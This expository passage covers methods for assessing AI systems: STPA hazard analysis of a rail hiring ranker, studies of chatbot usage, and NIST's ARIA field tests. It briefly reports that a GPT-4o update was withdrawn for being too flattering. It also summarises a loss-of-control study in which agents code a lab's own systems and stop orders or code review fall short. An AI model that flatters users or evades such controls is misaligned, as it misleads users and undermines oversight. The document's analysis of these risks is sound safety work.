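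A loss is an outcome that someone with a stake in the system considers unacceptable. Engineers in aviation or nuclear power usually use the term for death, injury or damage. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) widens it for AI to include the loss of things like a patient's privacy or an artist's creativity. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss when other conditions are bad, and that somebody inside the system can prevent. In a system for hiring controllers, a signal failure is an outside condition, but appointing a controller who can't deal with one is a hazard. Analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint, which is a condition that the system must meet.

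| Who loses | Loss | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | A qualified person loses a fair chance of the job | The ranker screens out qualified people and nobody notices | The operator must catch wrongful rejections while the post is still open |
| Staff | A screener takes the blame for a decision she could not properly make | Screeners answer for rankings they have no time or information to check | Nobody answers for a decision without the means to make it |
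| Passengers | Passengers are hurt or stranded during a disruption | New controllers start work without anyone knowing how they handle disruption | Every controller must show this skill before starting |

The control structure is a diagram of who or what constrains whom, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. It can also be written as a table. Some entries are guesses about an invented company, and a real operator would check them with its staff.

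| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | Set hiring targets | HR screeners | Days taken to fill each post |
| Vendor | Sets criteria and updates the model | Ranker | Complaints and contract renewals |
| Ranker | Orders the applications | HR screeners | None, unless someone logs overrides |
| HR screeners | Accept, override or refer a ranking | Applicants | The hiring manager's view of the shortlist |
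| Hiring manager | Makes appointments | New controllers | Interviews, but perhaps not later performance |

The last column already contains warnings. Managers see how fast the screeners work but not how well, and the vendor, which sets the criteria, may never learn how controllers perform.

The ranker's place in the table is debatable, since officially it only advises the screeners. Rismani and colleagues faced the same question with a hospital tool that warns doctors of possible infection. Doctors are in control if the hospital lets them ignore the warning, but the tool in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. No rule requires the rail screeners to follow the ranking, but their growing habit of trusting the top-ranked applicants could have much the same effect.

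### Unsafe control actions and the scenarios behind them

An analyst asks when each control action would be unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to a screener's job of checking and overriding rankings.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when safety requires it | She leaves a qualified applicant near the bottom |
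| Given when it causes harm | She overrides a sound ranking because the chatbot's summary is misleading |
| Given too early or too late | She corrects a ranking after the rejection has gone out |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | She checks rankings carefully for the first month and then stops |

Each entry has to include the context, because accepting a ranking is usually harmless. A full entry would read, "The screener does not override the ranking when a qualified applicant is near the bottom, so the operator rejects that applicant without anyone noticing."

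The last step is to explain why a sensible person or a working program would take the unsafe action. Beginners often get stuck here, so Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposed a formal structure for scenarios, which also makes gaps easier to find. The analyst works backwards from the unsafe action. For the Mars lander, Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the engine shutdown to a process model that wrongly showed the craft on the ground, and traces that error to false signals from the legs.

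In a possible scenario for the applicants, a woman who has dispatched ambulances for eight years ranks 140th out of 200 because her résumé contains few railway terms. The screener believes that anyone ranked so low is unqualified, has never seen evidence otherwise, and doesn't open her application. The design requirement is that screeners read a random 20 of the low-ranked applications, with the scores hidden, before each batch of rejections goes out, and hold the batch if they find anyone they would have shortlisted. This check would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one in five low-ranked applications, but about 80% of the time it would miss a fault that affects one in a hundred. Applicants therefore also need a way to request a human review while the post is open.

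In the scenario for staff, accepting the software's ranking takes one click, while overriding it takes a written justification, and managers judge screeners by how fast they fill posts. A screener has doubts about the top candidate but accepts the ranking. When the appointment goes badly, her name is beside it in the log. Her managers believe she was free to object, because they have never seen the extra work and delay an objection causes her. The scenario implies that accepting and overriding must take the same effort, targets must allow for reading time, and the log must record what information the screener could see.

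Passengers could come to harm even if the ranker and the screener both worked well. Suppose the vendor's criteria reward railway experience and an unbroken employment record. The hiring manager assumes that anyone at the top of the list can cope with a crisis, so asks about other things at interview. Months later a signal fails, the new controller freezes, and trains stand outside stations for hours. The operations department learns from this, but nobody tells HR or the vendor. Testing the ranker alone would have shown only that it applied its criteria accurately. The requirement is therefore that every finalist handles a simulated disruption before receiving an offer, and that the results go to whoever sets the criteria.

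The vendor could also undo these precautions by updating its model. Rismani and colleagues found that such changes can lead to loss scenarios specific to AI, because conventional STPA assumes a system's capabilities are fixed. The operator could require the vendor to announce every update in advance, and could repeat the blind reading before accepting it.

Requirements of this kind are useful because someone can check whether the system meets them. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a robot that assists with breast screening, lists the forms they can take, including better interfaces, time limits, confirmation steps and procedural safeguards. Each requirement also adds a control that can fail. For instance, screeners may skip the blind reading in a busy week. The analyst therefore has to repeat the last two steps on the revised design.

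### What analysts have found in AI systems

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems: the hospital tool, which predicts sepsis in premature babies; a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses; and programs that generate images for storyboards. In their clearest example of a hazard that other methods miss, a doctor who trusts the sepsis warnings too much, or misreads them, may misdiagnose a baby even though the model has passed tests of accuracy and fairness. They also found that feedback was missing between the teams that collect data and the teams that build models from it.

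The amount of information gathering varied by case. For the hospital tool, the lead author held one preliminary meeting with the developers and relied mainly on a published article. The insulin case took monthly meetings over eight months, and the image generators took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The study shows that the method can be applied to very different kinds of AI. It doesn't show how many of the hazards would have occurred, and it doesn't rule out that an experienced nurse could have named the same ones without the method.

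Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried the method on a chatbot that recommends walking trails. With a language model's help, they identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. One hazard was that the chatbot might send walkers into ecologically sensitive areas. Generating the hazards took minutes and cost less than two dollars, but people still had to decide which hazards mattered, and the researchers designed controls for only three.

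Even those designs needed revision. Hong and colleagues had proposed a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot, then realised that nobody had the job of watching it and that frequent false alarms would lead people to ignore it. They added automatic alerts, a process for removing false alarms, and a named person to check in with the operator every month. They also warned that the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable once it covers more than the most severe losses.

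At the other extreme, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a generic company that develops frontier AI and lets AI agents write code for its own systems. They combined STPA with two related methods and worked from public documents. They found that an order to stop an agent can come too late because the warning sits in a queue or the company's approval procedure is slow. Published safety policies also named someone who could widen an internal deployment early, but nobody with the matching power to narrow it. Companies may have such a person, so the finding is only about what they disclose. The rail operator should still name someone who can suspend the ranker.

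One related method is to look for trouble that builds up through ordinary work. Carlucci and colleagues describe how staff might grant more and more exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each step is reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards. The researchers also expect that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code is more likely to confirm what the agent intended than to judge the code independently. A rail screener who reads the chatbot's summary before the application may do the same.

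Testing the model could not have uncovered a slow approval procedure, because the procedure is not part of the model. But Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they could not confirm that any of these problems occur in practice.

The best figure for the total effort comes from MIT's *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a presentation about a programme that trains staff to use generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, which comes to about 50 person-hours. They called the result accurate but not exhaustive. An operator that hires for safety-critical posts could easily spare that much time, though analysing its hiring system would probably take longer because the system has more parts.

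### Comparison with failure mode and effects analysis

The best-known method for listing component failures is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s. Engineers list each component, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure. In the common version, they score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores, so a failure that scores 7, 4 and 5 gets 140. The team deals with the highest-scoring failures first.

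FMEA would work well on parts of the rail tool. Suppose the component that reads résumés garbles two-column ones. An engineer checking each component would probably find this quickly and could estimate how often it happens. The passenger scenario is harder to find this way because every component in it works as intended. A thoughtful team could still list "criteria omit disruption skills" as a failure, so the methods differ partly in what they prompt people to ask.

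Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and more, at much lower cost. But they developed STPA, and the comparisons they cite come from conventional engineering. Carlucci and colleagues rejected FMEA because of how it works, without trying it. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) introduced both methods to 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies, but it spent only about five minutes on each method and recorded first impressions. None of this shows that STPA finds more in AI systems. The operator could sensibly use FMEA on the software and STPA on the hiring process around it.

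### Cascades through components and companies

Many AI products combine parts from several companies, which makes the control structure harder to draw. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary workplace chatbot for mental health. An employee writes that she is feeling overwhelmed. The system retrieves her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis. That classification brings up the company's crisis plan, and another model writes a therapeutic reply to match. The company now has a high-priority case and a formal report on file because of a passing remark about stress.

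Effects can build up from one part of a system to the next, which Neumann and Singh call a component cascade. Testing each part separately can miss this because the parts receive different input once they are connected. Suppose the crisis classifier wrongly flags 1 in 100 ordinary remarks when it sees them alone, but 5 in 100 when it also sees weeks of messages about deadlines. A company whose employees send 2,000 such remarks a month would get 100 false alarms instead of the 20 it expected from testing the classifier alone.

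The same events are also a stakeholder cascade, in which different organisations control different parts and none can see the whole. The classifier's maker may have set it to flag doubtful cases, assuming a person would check them. The employer may have assumed flagged cases were real. The developer of the model that writes the reply could test it thoroughly and find its replies kind and appropriate. An auditor of the finished chatbot might notice too many reports but be unable to tell where they came from or which company should fix the problem.

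An analyst can use STPA to examine this case. The unsafe control action is filing a report when the employee is not in crisis. It happens because the system's process model is wrong and the system gets no feedback from her about how she is. One requirement would be that a trained person speaks to her before anyone files a report, within an hour in case the crisis is real. Another would be that every supplier knows what its output triggers. Neumann and Singh recommend tracing data as it passes between components, but they have not tested a method for doing so on a working system.

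### Limits of the analysis

An STPA depends heavily on who draws the diagram. If HR drew it for the rail operator, it might end with the appointment and leave passengers out. A trade union might start with the managers who set the targets. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could have drawn a different structure from the same documents and found different hazards. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds do the work and compare their lists. The operator could also show the diagram to its screeners, who know which arrows don't match what happens in practice.

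The method gives no probabilities either, so the list can include both a mistake that happens every day and one that may never happen. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left their list unranked because any estimate of likelihood from public documents would have looked more precise than it was. The rail operator can still begin with harms that are severe or hard to undo, and with requirements that cost little. The blind readings would later give the operator some real frequencies.

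STPA is weakest where nobody is in control. Rismani and colleagues note that describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves out much of how people influence one another. If applicants across the country learn to write for the ranker, and other rail companies buy the same product, no single controller decides the result. An analyst can include "applicants copy the phrases that rank well" as a scenario, and can require the operator to keep comparing scores with results in the simulated disruptions. But the diagram can't show how many applicants will copy those phrases, or who across the industry will lose out as a result. Adding a regulator above all the companies would not help much by itself, because the regulator would have no feedback until somebody measured the market.

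## Finding out who uses the system and what they do with it

The claim that applicants copy the phrases that rank well is a guess until somebody finds out how many applicants do it. The rail operator can't tell from its own records, because it receives only the finished applications. If applicants used a chatbot, the company that runs it has the conversations. The applicants know why they did it, and the forums where they swap tips may show where the idea came from.

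Researchers can learn how people use an AI system from four kinds of evidence, each of which misses different things.

| Source | What it shows | Whom it misses | How it can mislead | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | What people typed, how often, and how this changes | Non-users, and users of rival products | Researchers have to guess at purposes and consequences | A company analyses conversations that people thought of as private |
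| Surveys | How many people use or avoid a system, and the reasons they give | People who don't respond, and very small groups | People forget, or understand a question differently | Low, since respondents choose what to reveal |
| Interviews and observation on site | Reasons, workarounds, and what happens away from the screen | Everyone outside a few places | Volunteers may be unusual, and people behave differently when watched | The researcher knows who said what, and may also see bystanders |
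| Online communities | Shared tips, new uses and norms | People who never post | A few keen members may write most of the posts | Anyone can trace a quoted post to its author with a search engine |

Chatbots are a good case for comparing these methods, because researchers have tried all of them there.

### From conversations to clusters

Logs are the fullest record of what people do with a chatbot, but reading them is intrusive, and no team could read millions of messages a day. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Anthropic uses language models to read conversations with its assistant, Claude, so that analysts see only descriptions of groups of conversations.

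Suppose several thousand people have asked Claude to adapt a résumé to a job advertisement. Clio would process their conversations in six steps.

1. It extracts features, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. Some, such as the number of turns, are simple counts. For the topic, a model writes a short summary under instructions to leave out private details, so a conversation that names a depot and a former boss becomes "adapt a résumé to a job advertisement".
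2. It clusters the summaries. Software turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then picks a set number of centres, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. "Tailor a CV to a vacancy" joins the résumé group although it shares hardly any words with the other summaries.
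3. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. The number of accounts matters because one person might have two hundred conversations about the same rare illness.
4. A model looks at a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. A model checks these descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
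6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to résumés.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94 per cent in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier. Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations, and it can reveal patterns that no single conversation would. For example, Anthropic found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke its rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also showed that Anthropic's safety filters often flagged innocent requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain so much personal information.

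Tamkin and colleagues audited the results from 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. But they offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract private information from Clio's output. The paper gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. A minimum of 50 would hide 30 people who were all using Claude in the same dangerous way, and Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, however serious. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum sizes and the final check, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Users' privacy therefore depends partly on Anthropic's internal rules about who may run which kind of search.

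Outside researchers can't easily check the results because they would need the original conversations, which Anthropic can't share without giving up the privacy that Clio is supposed to protect. Companies also have commercial reasons not to reveal much about their customers. An outsider could run the same steps on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share for research. This would test the method but not Anthropic's findings about Claude, and WildChat's users behave differently. For example, they ask for a great many image-generation prompts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) provides totals for 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries, but OpenAI's own classifier sorted the messages before they were counted.

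Researchers can ask users for their data instead of relying on the companies. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared a year of ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers used their own categories to analyse 3.4 million conversations from adults. The weakness is that people who agree to share may have less sensitive conversations than people who refuse.

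Even complete chat logs don't record what users do outside the conversation. In the Rutgers panel's conversations about politics, users asked for evidence in only 0.22 per cent and brought in an outside source in 0.36 per cent. These figures don't establish that few users check what ChatGPT tells them, because a user might open a newspaper's website in another tab or ask a friend. Researchers could learn about such checks only by interviewing users or observing them in person.

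### What people ask ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed personal details, and a language model then assigned each message to one of 24 categories. These were fixed in advance, whereas Clio finds its groups in the data. The model was also given up to ten earlier messages, because a request like "10 more" is unclear by itself. No researcher read the messages, but the team compared the model's choices with human judgements on conversations from WildChat.

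Three topics accounted for about 77 per cent of use. Practical guidance, at about 29 per cent, is advice fitted to the person, such as a training plan for a runner. Seeking information, at 24 per cent by mid-2025, covers facts that are the same for everyone, such as a marathon's qualifying times. Writing was also at 24 per cent, and about two thirds of it was changes to text the user had supplied. Messages about relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 per cent.

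People on ChatGPT's consumer plans were sending about 2.63 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9 per cent comes to about 50 million messages a day, or 350 million a week. The number of people involved depends on how many each person sends. If they sent 50 a week each, there would be 7 million of them, or 1 per cent of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users at the time. If they sent five a week each, there would be 70 million, or 10 per cent. The share of messages is consistent with both cases, although a company would worry about them for different reasons. Search Engine Land put the number of weekly users at over 900 million in February 2026, so a habit that one user in a hundred has would involve over nine million people.

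People probably bring emotional matters to ChatGPT more often than the 1.9 per cent figure suggests. Each message gets only one category, so a request for help with a letter to an estranged father may count as writing. The sample also excludes users who said they were under 18, users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, and deleted conversations, which may well include the most personal ones.

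OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) provides newer figures, which run to September 2026. They are based on a million classified messages a month from the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and exclude business accounts and the coding agent Codex. Rijo (2026) examines the data in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
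|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work (any topic) | 51.6% | 32.2% |

A use's share of messages can fall while the number of messages grows. Chatterji and colleagues report that total messages grew more than fivefold between July 2024 and July 2025, so the number of writing messages more than tripled even though writing's share fell by a third. The decline in technical help also doesn't mean that people have stopped using AI to program. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to other tools, which these logs don't cover.

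Joining the two sets of figures is also risky. Both used the same written instructions for the classifier, but Chatterji and colleagues put writing at 36 per cent for July 2024, about two points above the newer figure. They put work-related messages at 47 per cent for June 2024, more than four points below the newer figure for July. Someone who compared their 27 per cent for June 2025 with the new 32.2 per cent might conclude that work use was recovering, when the difference could easily come from a change in the sample.

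In the newer data, users with typically feminine first names sent 51.8 per cent of messages in September 2026, up from 42.2 per cent in July 2024. The share sent by people aged 65 and over tripled, but only to 2.7 per cent.

### People who never appear in the logs

Of the four sources, only surveys can estimate how many people do not use a system. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults and found that 51 per cent did not use chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Why don’t people use chatbots?* that 77 per cent of people aged 65 and over did not use them, compared with 34 per cent of those under 30.

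Most non-users had more than one reason. Asked about major reasons, 60 per cent said they weren't interested, 54 per cent were concerned about what would happen to their personal information, and 45 per cent didn't trust chatbots to be accurate. Only 3 per cent feared that others would judge them. Not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason for 29 per cent of non-users, or about one US adult in seven, so some of this non-use is involuntary. Only 5 per cent of non-users thought it very or extremely likely that they would start using one within a year.

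These people matter to anyone who plans to replace an older service with a chatbot. If the rail operator answered applicants' questions only through a chatbot, its logs might show quick answers and satisfied users, but they would not include the applicants who gave up or who would not type their employment history into it.

Some people who don't use chatbots still use AI in other products. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues report that 60 per cent of the same sample read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Only 49 per cent used chatbots, so at least 11 per cent of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot. Researchers studying "non-users" therefore have to specify which product those people don't use.

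Survey estimates from different pollsters can also be hard to compare. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University poll from May 2026 in which 65 per cent of US adults said they had used a large language model in the past week. That is well above Pew's 49 per cent for any use at all, and three months of growth are unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in recruitment and wording may have contributed, since some respondents could have counted search summaries as language models. Following the trend within either series is safer than comparing the two.

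In the Elon poll, 39 per cent of language model users said they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers, and 22 per cent said they had felt manipulated. Logs can't show these worries. But the answers don't measure over-reliance, because a person who relies on a chatbot too much may not notice.

### Uses that designers did not plan

Interviews give a better idea of how a habit forms. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) summarises two studies by Skjuve and colleagues of Replika, an AI companion app. In one, 18 users described in interviews relationships they found rewarding, and valued that the chatbot seemed accepting and didn't judge them. The other followed 25 users for 12 weeks and found that the relationships usually grew gradually, though users differed greatly in how much they disclosed. These groups are too small to show how common such relationships are,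 and they probably didn't include people who tried Replika briefly and then deleted it.

Online communities show what users work out together. Wu also cites a 2026 study of Reddit by Huang and colleagues, who found that other members' replies could make turning to AI for emotional support seem legitimate, or could challenge it. Someone who wonders whether it is strange to confide in a chatbot may get an answer from strangers within the hour, without the developer's involvement.

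Companion communities have also given their own meaning to changes that a company might regard as routine. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Lai reviews research on two cases. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users saw the change as their companion's death and felt betrayed. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users grieved because they believed their companion could not exist anywhere else, while others tried to "reincarnate" theirs on a different service, which no designer had planned for.

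The same thing happened with GPT-4o, a general-purpose product. OpenAI released the model in May 2024 and made it the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. During that time, OpenAI had to reverse an update that made the model too flattering. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

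Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described dependence on it for work. One creative professional called its sudden loss a "huge blow to business". Users had spent months learning its quirks and building routines around them. Many objected to losing the choice of model, and some called that choice a right. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes Japanese users who expressed similar grief and English-speaking users who complained only about weaker reasoning.

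Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest. Lai's evidence is that posts about being forced to switch were more likely to use the language of rights. This shows only an association, because the posts date from the same few days and software identified the themes by matching phrases. People who already thought in terms of rights may have described the change that way.

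The posts also come from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, when ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users. Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and also includes posts about changes to the model while it was still available. But Wu searched for the same hashtag, and someone who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to write #keep4o. Collecting more posts this way would not show what share of users minded.

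The posts also can't establish that the new models were worse. People using the hashtag called them "cold" and "soulless", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that no published study had yet measured such claims. The posts are good evidence that some people had come to depend on one particular model, and of how they depended on it. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their existing uses and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It could have learned both by interviewing heavy users before it set a date.

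Studying these communities intrudes on their members' privacy. Someone who posts about crying all morning over a chatbot is writing in public, but probably doesn't expect to appear in a research paper. Researchers can paraphrase distinctive posts to make them harder to trace, but readers then have to trust that the paraphrase is accurate.

### When the sources disagree

Evidence on the emotional use of chatbots conflicts. Chatterji and colleagues cite Zao-Sanders's estimate, drawn from online posts and articles, that therapy and companionship is the most common use of generative AI. Gizmodo compared OpenAI's small percentage with Common Sense Media's finding that about one in three teenagers use chatbots for social interaction and relationships. In Pew's survey, one adult in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. The Rutgers researchers classed 22 per cent of conversations as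 about health, and about a fifth of those as emotional support, or about 4.4 per cent of the total.

The way to begin is to write down what each figure counts and who could not have been in it.

| Unit | Emotional or personal use | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to ChatGPT, 2024–25 | 1.9% | Under-18s, business plans, deleted conversations, other chatbots |
| ChatGPT conversations from US volunteers, 2025–26 | About 4.4% | Everyone who declined to share |
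| US adults, February 2026 | 10% | Under-18s, and people who would not admit to it |
| Teenagers | About 33% | Adults |
| Online posts and articles | First among all uses | People who never post |

Some of the conflict is only apparent. The teenage figure can't contradict OpenAI's logs, because the study of those logs excluded users under 18. The ranking from online posts measures what people find worth discussing, and people rarely post about routine uses such as asking for a recipe.

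The remaining figures can be compared by converting them to messages a week. Of 100 US adults, about 49 use chatbots and 10 use them for emotional support. In July 2025, ChatGPT's users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At that rate the 49 would send about 1,270 messages a week, and 1.9 per cent of those is 24. Shared among 10 people, that is two or three messages a week each, which is quite plausible. The calculation assumes that Americans resemble ChatGPT's users worldwide and that the 1.9 per cent still held in 2026, but it shows that Pew and OpenAI can both be right.

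If a gap remains, the researcher should compare definitions. The Rutgers figure is more than twice OpenAI's, and it counts conversations, whereas OpenAI's counts messages. Definitions alone can have an effect of this size. The Rutgers researchers put health at 10.2 per cent when they counted only each conversation's main subject, and at 22 per cent when a classifier checked every conversation for health content. Chatterji and colleagues published their instructions and 100,000 classified WildChat messages, so a researcher could apply the Rutgers definition to the same messages and see how much of the gap disappears.

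The remaining questions are worth pursuing only if the answers would change a decision. For example, a company about to withdraw a model needs to know how many people rely on it heavily, which none of the five figures shows. The company could count the accounts that have more than, say, twenty personal conversations a month with the model, publish the total as a broad range so that outsiders can question it, and interview some of the account holders who agree. It would then know how many people the withdrawal might hurt, but not whether the conversations had been good for them. Researchers have tried to find that out through experiments on loneliness.

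## Testing the system with people in realistic conditions

Logs and surveys can show how many people confide in a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot makes them lonelier, because lonely people may use chatbots more. To find out whether the chatbot is the cause, researchers have to vary who has access and compare the results, ideally assigning access at random so that the groups differ only by chance. Many decisions don't require such an experiment, such as when an employer wants to know whether a chatbot answers questions about annual leave correctly.

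| Method | What happens | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | A tester sends fixed questions | Whether the answers to those questions are acceptable | What people would really ask, and how they would take the answers |
| Rating with user profiles | An evaluator learns who is asking, then rates the answer | Whether the same answer is riskier for some people | Whether such a person would act on it |
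| Red teaming | People try to make the system break its rules | That a failure is possible, and how to cause it | How often it happens in ordinary use |
| Field test | Ordinary people use the system for realistic purposes | What they ask and what they think of the answers | Whether they would have done as well without it |
| Randomised task | Some people get the system, others don't, and all do the same task | Whether access changes how well they do that task | What happens once use becomes a habit |
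| Long field experiment | People gain or lose access for weeks of ordinary life | Whether access changes their lives over that period | Effects on everyone outside the experiment |

People often mistakenly use evidence from one row of the table to support a claim that belongs further down. For example, a vendor's test on 500 old applications can't show whether screeners draw up better shortlists with the ranker. The decisions listed in the rail operator's context brief determine how far down the table it needs to go.

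### Three kinds of test on the same chatbots

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement science, has tried scripted prompts, red teaming and field testing on the same systems. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot had three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, a chatbot discusses a series without giving away later episodes. In Meal Planner, it fits recipes to a person's diet, and in Pathfinder, it plans a trip.

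These scenarios stand in for more serious risks. The draft plan, *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), uses spoilers to represent dangerous information that a chatbot should withhold, meals to represent systems that work worse for some groups, and trips to represent confident falsehoods. Using stand-ins lets NIST test safely and reuse the scenarios. But someone who wants to know how *Friends* ends will probably give up sooner than someone who wants to make a weapon, so a good score on spoilers is weak evidence that a chatbot would withhold information about weapons.

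Seven annotators judged 508 dialogues between testers and applications, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk that the application is not valid and reliable (roughly, that it doesn't do its job dependably). NIST published full scores for three of the applications.

| | A, Pathfinder | B, TV Spoilers | C, Meal Planner |
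|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing (scripted prompts) | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators' score | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers' score | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing, combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST (2025) warns that comparisons across the columns are not meaningful, because each column covers a different application doing a different task. The table therefore doesn't establish that C is worse than A, but reading down a column shows how one application fared in different tests.

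In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain how NIST combined the scores. For red teaming and field testing, it took the mean of the annotators' score and the testers' score. Model testing has only an annotators' score, since nobody was using the application for a purpose of their own. The overall score is the highest of the three results. For application B, the field testing score is (3.58 + 5.00) / 2 = 4.29, which is also the overall score because the other two results are 2.29 and 3.55.

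Application B did well on scripted prompts and worse with people. The script had only three prompts, all about *Friends*, whereas field testers chose their own series. They gave B a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers but 5 each for being unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. B may have avoided spoilers by telling people too little.

The choice of average also matters here. For field testing, NIST used medians to combine answers. The median of B's five questionnaire scores (0, 1.67, 5, 5 and 5) is 5, and their mean is 3.33. Using the mean would have given B a field testing score of about 3.46 and an overall score of 3.55, the score from red teaming. Someone who sees only the 4.29 can't tell that it depends on this choice, which is a good reason to publish the whole table, as NIST did.

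Application C did badly on scripted prompts and much better with people. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that field testers may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that C may handle automated single prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble real meal planning. The first explanation can't account for most of the gap, because annotators also read the field dialogues and scored them 3.56 (lower scores are better). On whether C performed its basic function, annotators gave the scripted dialogues 9.00 and the field dialogues 1.88. The script is a more likely explanation. Its eight prompts were all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one asked for them "the more raw, the better".

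Taking the highest score is cautious, since a good result in one test can't offset a bad result in another. But it also gives a lot of weight to the noisiest test. Suppose an application's true score is 3 in all three tests, and each measurement has a typical error of 1 point. The highest of the three will average about 3.8. C's overall score of 6.30 comes entirely from a few scripted dialogues, so even a perfect field test would not have lowered it.

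The published scores are based on small samples of 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions, and Greenberg and colleagues don't yet calculate the uncertainty. Annotators are also an imperfect standard. In one set of 741 judgements about whether an application had broken its rules, they could not tell in 111. The pilot is useful mainly for showing that tests with and without people can disagree in either direction.

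NIST has since begun helping organisations design their own tests. In September 2026 it published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an evaluation in this style. A month earlier it had released a draft of a broader framework called TEVV-Athlon, after "test, evaluation, verification and validation". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method in which an organisation builds an assessment from "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", the concepts it wants to measure. For the rail operator, an event might be a morning of screening, a tool might be a log of overrides, and a block might be over-reliance.

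TEVV-Athlon is still a draft, and NIST (2026) took comments on it until 6 October. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, compliance consultant Larry Marks (2026) warns against treating it as a checklist and argues that completing the process is not the same as understanding the evaluation. An operator could hold every event and still misread the result if it looked only at a total like C's 6.30.

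### The same answer for different people

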